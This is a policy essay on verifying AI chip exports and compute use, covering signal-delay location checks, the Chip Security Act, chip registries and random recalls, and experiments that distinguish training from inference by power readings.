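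The usual argument against such a law is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, extra compute does the work of extra researchers, so a country with far more chips could slow down and still recover its lead. This depends on export controls continuing to work. China might also pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone could use more compute than all Chinese companies owned combined.

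## Tests of methods for verifying chips and data centres

Rules on compute can be enforced only if someone outside a company can check where its chips are and what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit described an early design for such checks in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory, the developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would compare a sample of snapshots with the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

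Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. They include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews and whistleblower programmes for staff. The main technical methods have reached very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | Stage in December 2026 |
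|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a site | In use |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Product in use |
| Satellite images | Where large sites are | In use by researchers |
| Chip's own power and activity readings | Whether it is training a model | Laboratory prototype |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Whether it is training a model | Laboratory prototype |
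| Meter on a site's power supply | Whether the site is training a model | Computer simulation |
| Full chip registry, random recall of chips | Whether chips are missing | Proposal |
| Taps on the network between chips | What data the chips exchange | Proposal |
| Expiring licences, secure modules | Whether a chip's use is permitted | Early design |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

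greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion and indirect routes also cause delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining measurements from several landmarks to narrow down a chip's location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal behind much of this work, says the method is far less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. GPS signals are also too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

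Location checks for export controls don't need to be very precise. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip replied to a server in Johor within 12 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,800 km, and so outside China. Data centres in countries that border China would need closer landmark servers.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the method would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of servers. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. The method can't follow chips through shipping and storage, because chips must be switched on and connected to reply. It also depends on secure servers and on measurements that the chip's owner cannot distort.

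CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections are the most feasible way to verify where chips are. CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It wants a certified outside organisation to run the servers used for the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

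NVIDIA has its own service, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of GPUs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was generally available for free. It estimates the GPUs' location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

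Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so location software is well past the prototype stage. But 100,000 is about 1.4% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators NVIDIA had sold outside China by late 2025. The announcement gives no error rate, and the number of GPUs covered does not show how well the software would work against an owner who wanted to deceive it.

### The Chip Security Act

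Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee allowed this mechanism to be regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, signal-delay checks, or another method the department approves. The Act could therefore become law without leading to location software on every chip.

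The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In July, Senator Banks's office reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two other bills meant to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the final text, which was due in December.

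The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment, but NVIDIA's software supports his account.

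*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the committee's text. The text asks for "periodic" inspections, which are much easier to prepare for than random ones, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the Act passed in December 2026, chips could be exported without the required mechanism until the end of 2027.

### Registries and inspections

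An inspector can't tell that chips are missing from a site without knowing which chips should be there. BIS, the export-control bureau, holds licence applications and shipping records, but these show what arrived over time, not what is there now. Some foreign data centres with special approval already have to keep inventories and report twice a year. A full registry would extend these requirements to every controlled chip.

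Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, video inspections as moderately effective and checks of shipping papers as weak. These ratings are judgements rather than test results. On-site inspections can still fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of deceiving inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the machines work and, where possible, to verify the chips' identity electronically.

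They also propose random recalls. BIS would choose serial numbers from the registry and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a share f of a large stock is missing and BIS asks for n chips:

chance of asking for at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were missing, 29 requests would give a 95% chance of detecting it. If only 1% were missing, the same chance would require 299 requests. These numbers barely depend on the size of the stock, so recalls would be easy for a buyer with 100,000 chips but burdensome for one with 500. Data centres already replace a few chips in every thousand each year because of faults.

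The bureau is short of staff and has outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of this work. No accreditation system exists yet.

### Licences that expire and chips that keep records

A chip with an expiring licence would work for a fixed time or amount of computation, then need a new electronic permit from its maker or a regulator. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless. But a software error or a stolen signing key could affect lawful data centres too, and other countries might not want to depend on chips whose licences a foreign government could let expire.

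A secure module would instead provide evidence of what a chip has done. Recent AI chips can already prove their identity, a process called attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how to extend attestation to the jobs the chips run. The operator would declare whether a job was training or inference and where in memory the model and data were. Protected software on the chip would check the declaration and issue a signed certificate. Inspectors would still need to know about every chip in the cluster.

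*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), proposes placing a secure processor beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check jobs against rules that governments could later update. Records of a chip's work might also show that a forbidden training run did not happen, but they would have to account for nearly all the computation the chip could have done. If 100,000 H100s ran for 90 days and records covered 95% of their work, the missing 5% would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European Union's threshold.

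*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this framework as still at an early design stage. A design that needed new chips would also take years to reach most data centres.

### Telling training from inference

Three experiments in 2026 tested ways to recognise training from its electricity use and other physical signs, without reading the model or its data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power supply of an entire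 data centre.

| Measurement | Data | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's own readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Current in the power cable, 10 million times a second | 930 recordings of 5 seconds on one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
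| Power of the whole site, at least twice a second | Simulated, in 5-minute periods | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day |

The site meter could work because power use during a training run rises and falls about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results. Inference handles many separate requests and has no steady cycle. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the meter would also react to any other job with a regular cycle.

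An accurate detector can still raise many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program caught 98.9% of training runs but also flagged 3.06% of other work. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were training, it would correctly flag about 99 jobs and wrongly flag about 303. About a quarter of the alarms would be real, so an alarm is better used as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation.

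Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it slowed training by 28 to 69%. In tests on small models, Kimpson and colleagues found that the only disguise that evaded their method required 93 to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a developer hiding a large run would need about two to four times as much compute, which would make the site itself harder to hide.

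These results are encouraging but come from small machines and simulations. The largest real system tested had eight GPUs, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384. The GPU's own readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so an outside regulator could rely on them only if the hardware protected them. An external probe avoids that problem but needs physical access to the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a program trained on one country's chips and models may fail on another's. It suggests giving inspectors temporary access to code so they can label examples and train the program on them. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because much of it looks like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the distinction between training and inference will become less reliable as the two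 grow more alike.

### Finding undeclared sites

None of these checks helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared facilities failed to reveal a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

For AI, that information could include satellite images, electricity purchases and chip sales. Thermal images could show that a smaller building was running, but many factories and ordinary data centres are warm too. An electricity company would notice a customer that drew 20 megawatts day and night, though it might not know what the customer was doing.

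As a rough estimate based on the size of site that Epoch AI searches for, images alone would usually reveal sites of about 100 megawatts, and adding good power and sales records could lower this threshold to about 20 megawatts. The table uses Abilene's ratio of chips to power and 40% utilisation.

| IT power | Compute (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Likely to be noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 124,000 | 24 days | Yes, from images |
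| 20 MW | 25,000 | 4 months | Probably, with power and sales records |
| 5 MW | 6,200 | 16 months | Probably not |

A site small enough to escape notice would be too slow for today's largest training runs, but it could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in under two months. Enforcing a strict treaty limit would therefore require chip accounting as well as images.

Chip accounting compares the number of chips made with the number at known sites. Estimates from company revenue are too rough for this. Companies will have bought roughly 52 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, so an error of 1% would be 520,000, about half the compute at Abilene. Serial numbers recorded at the factory would be far more exact, and they could be collected in a few places because so few companies make and package AI chips. The count would miss chips that China makes for itself unless China took part.

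### Security, trust, privacy and chips already sold

NVIDIA has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. Any feature that outsiders can contact might contain a flaw that attackers could use. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder how a chip works. The objection is much stronger against expiring licences than against a location check, which only requires the chip to identify itself and respond.

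The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that rushed requirements could damage "global trust in American semiconductor technologies", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Chinese regulators' questions about the H20 suggest this worry is realistic. Some companies, including GeoComply, have signed a letter supporting the bill. GeoComply sells location checks and would probably gain business. Publishing the software for outside inspection would reassure buyers more than a promise from the US government.

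Privacy depends on how much a device measures. A signal-delay check gives only a rough location and does not expose the data a chip is processing. Detailed measurements of a chip's power or other emissions are more sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover model designs and even users' text. A slow, site-wide meter should reveal much less, which is a good reason to prefer it if it works outside simulations.

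Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. Fleet Intelligence has weakened the claim about feasibility. The claim about location is partly right, because a chip in Singapore can serve a customer in China without moving. Location checks therefore have to be combined with checks on cloud customers.

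Millions of chips are already in use without any such mechanism. The H100 prototype suggests that a software update could add location checks to many of them, but an owner with something to hide would be unlikely to install it. These older chips should matter less as new ones arrive. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before a rule took effect would make up 38% of the stock after one year and 15% after two, even if none of them wore out.
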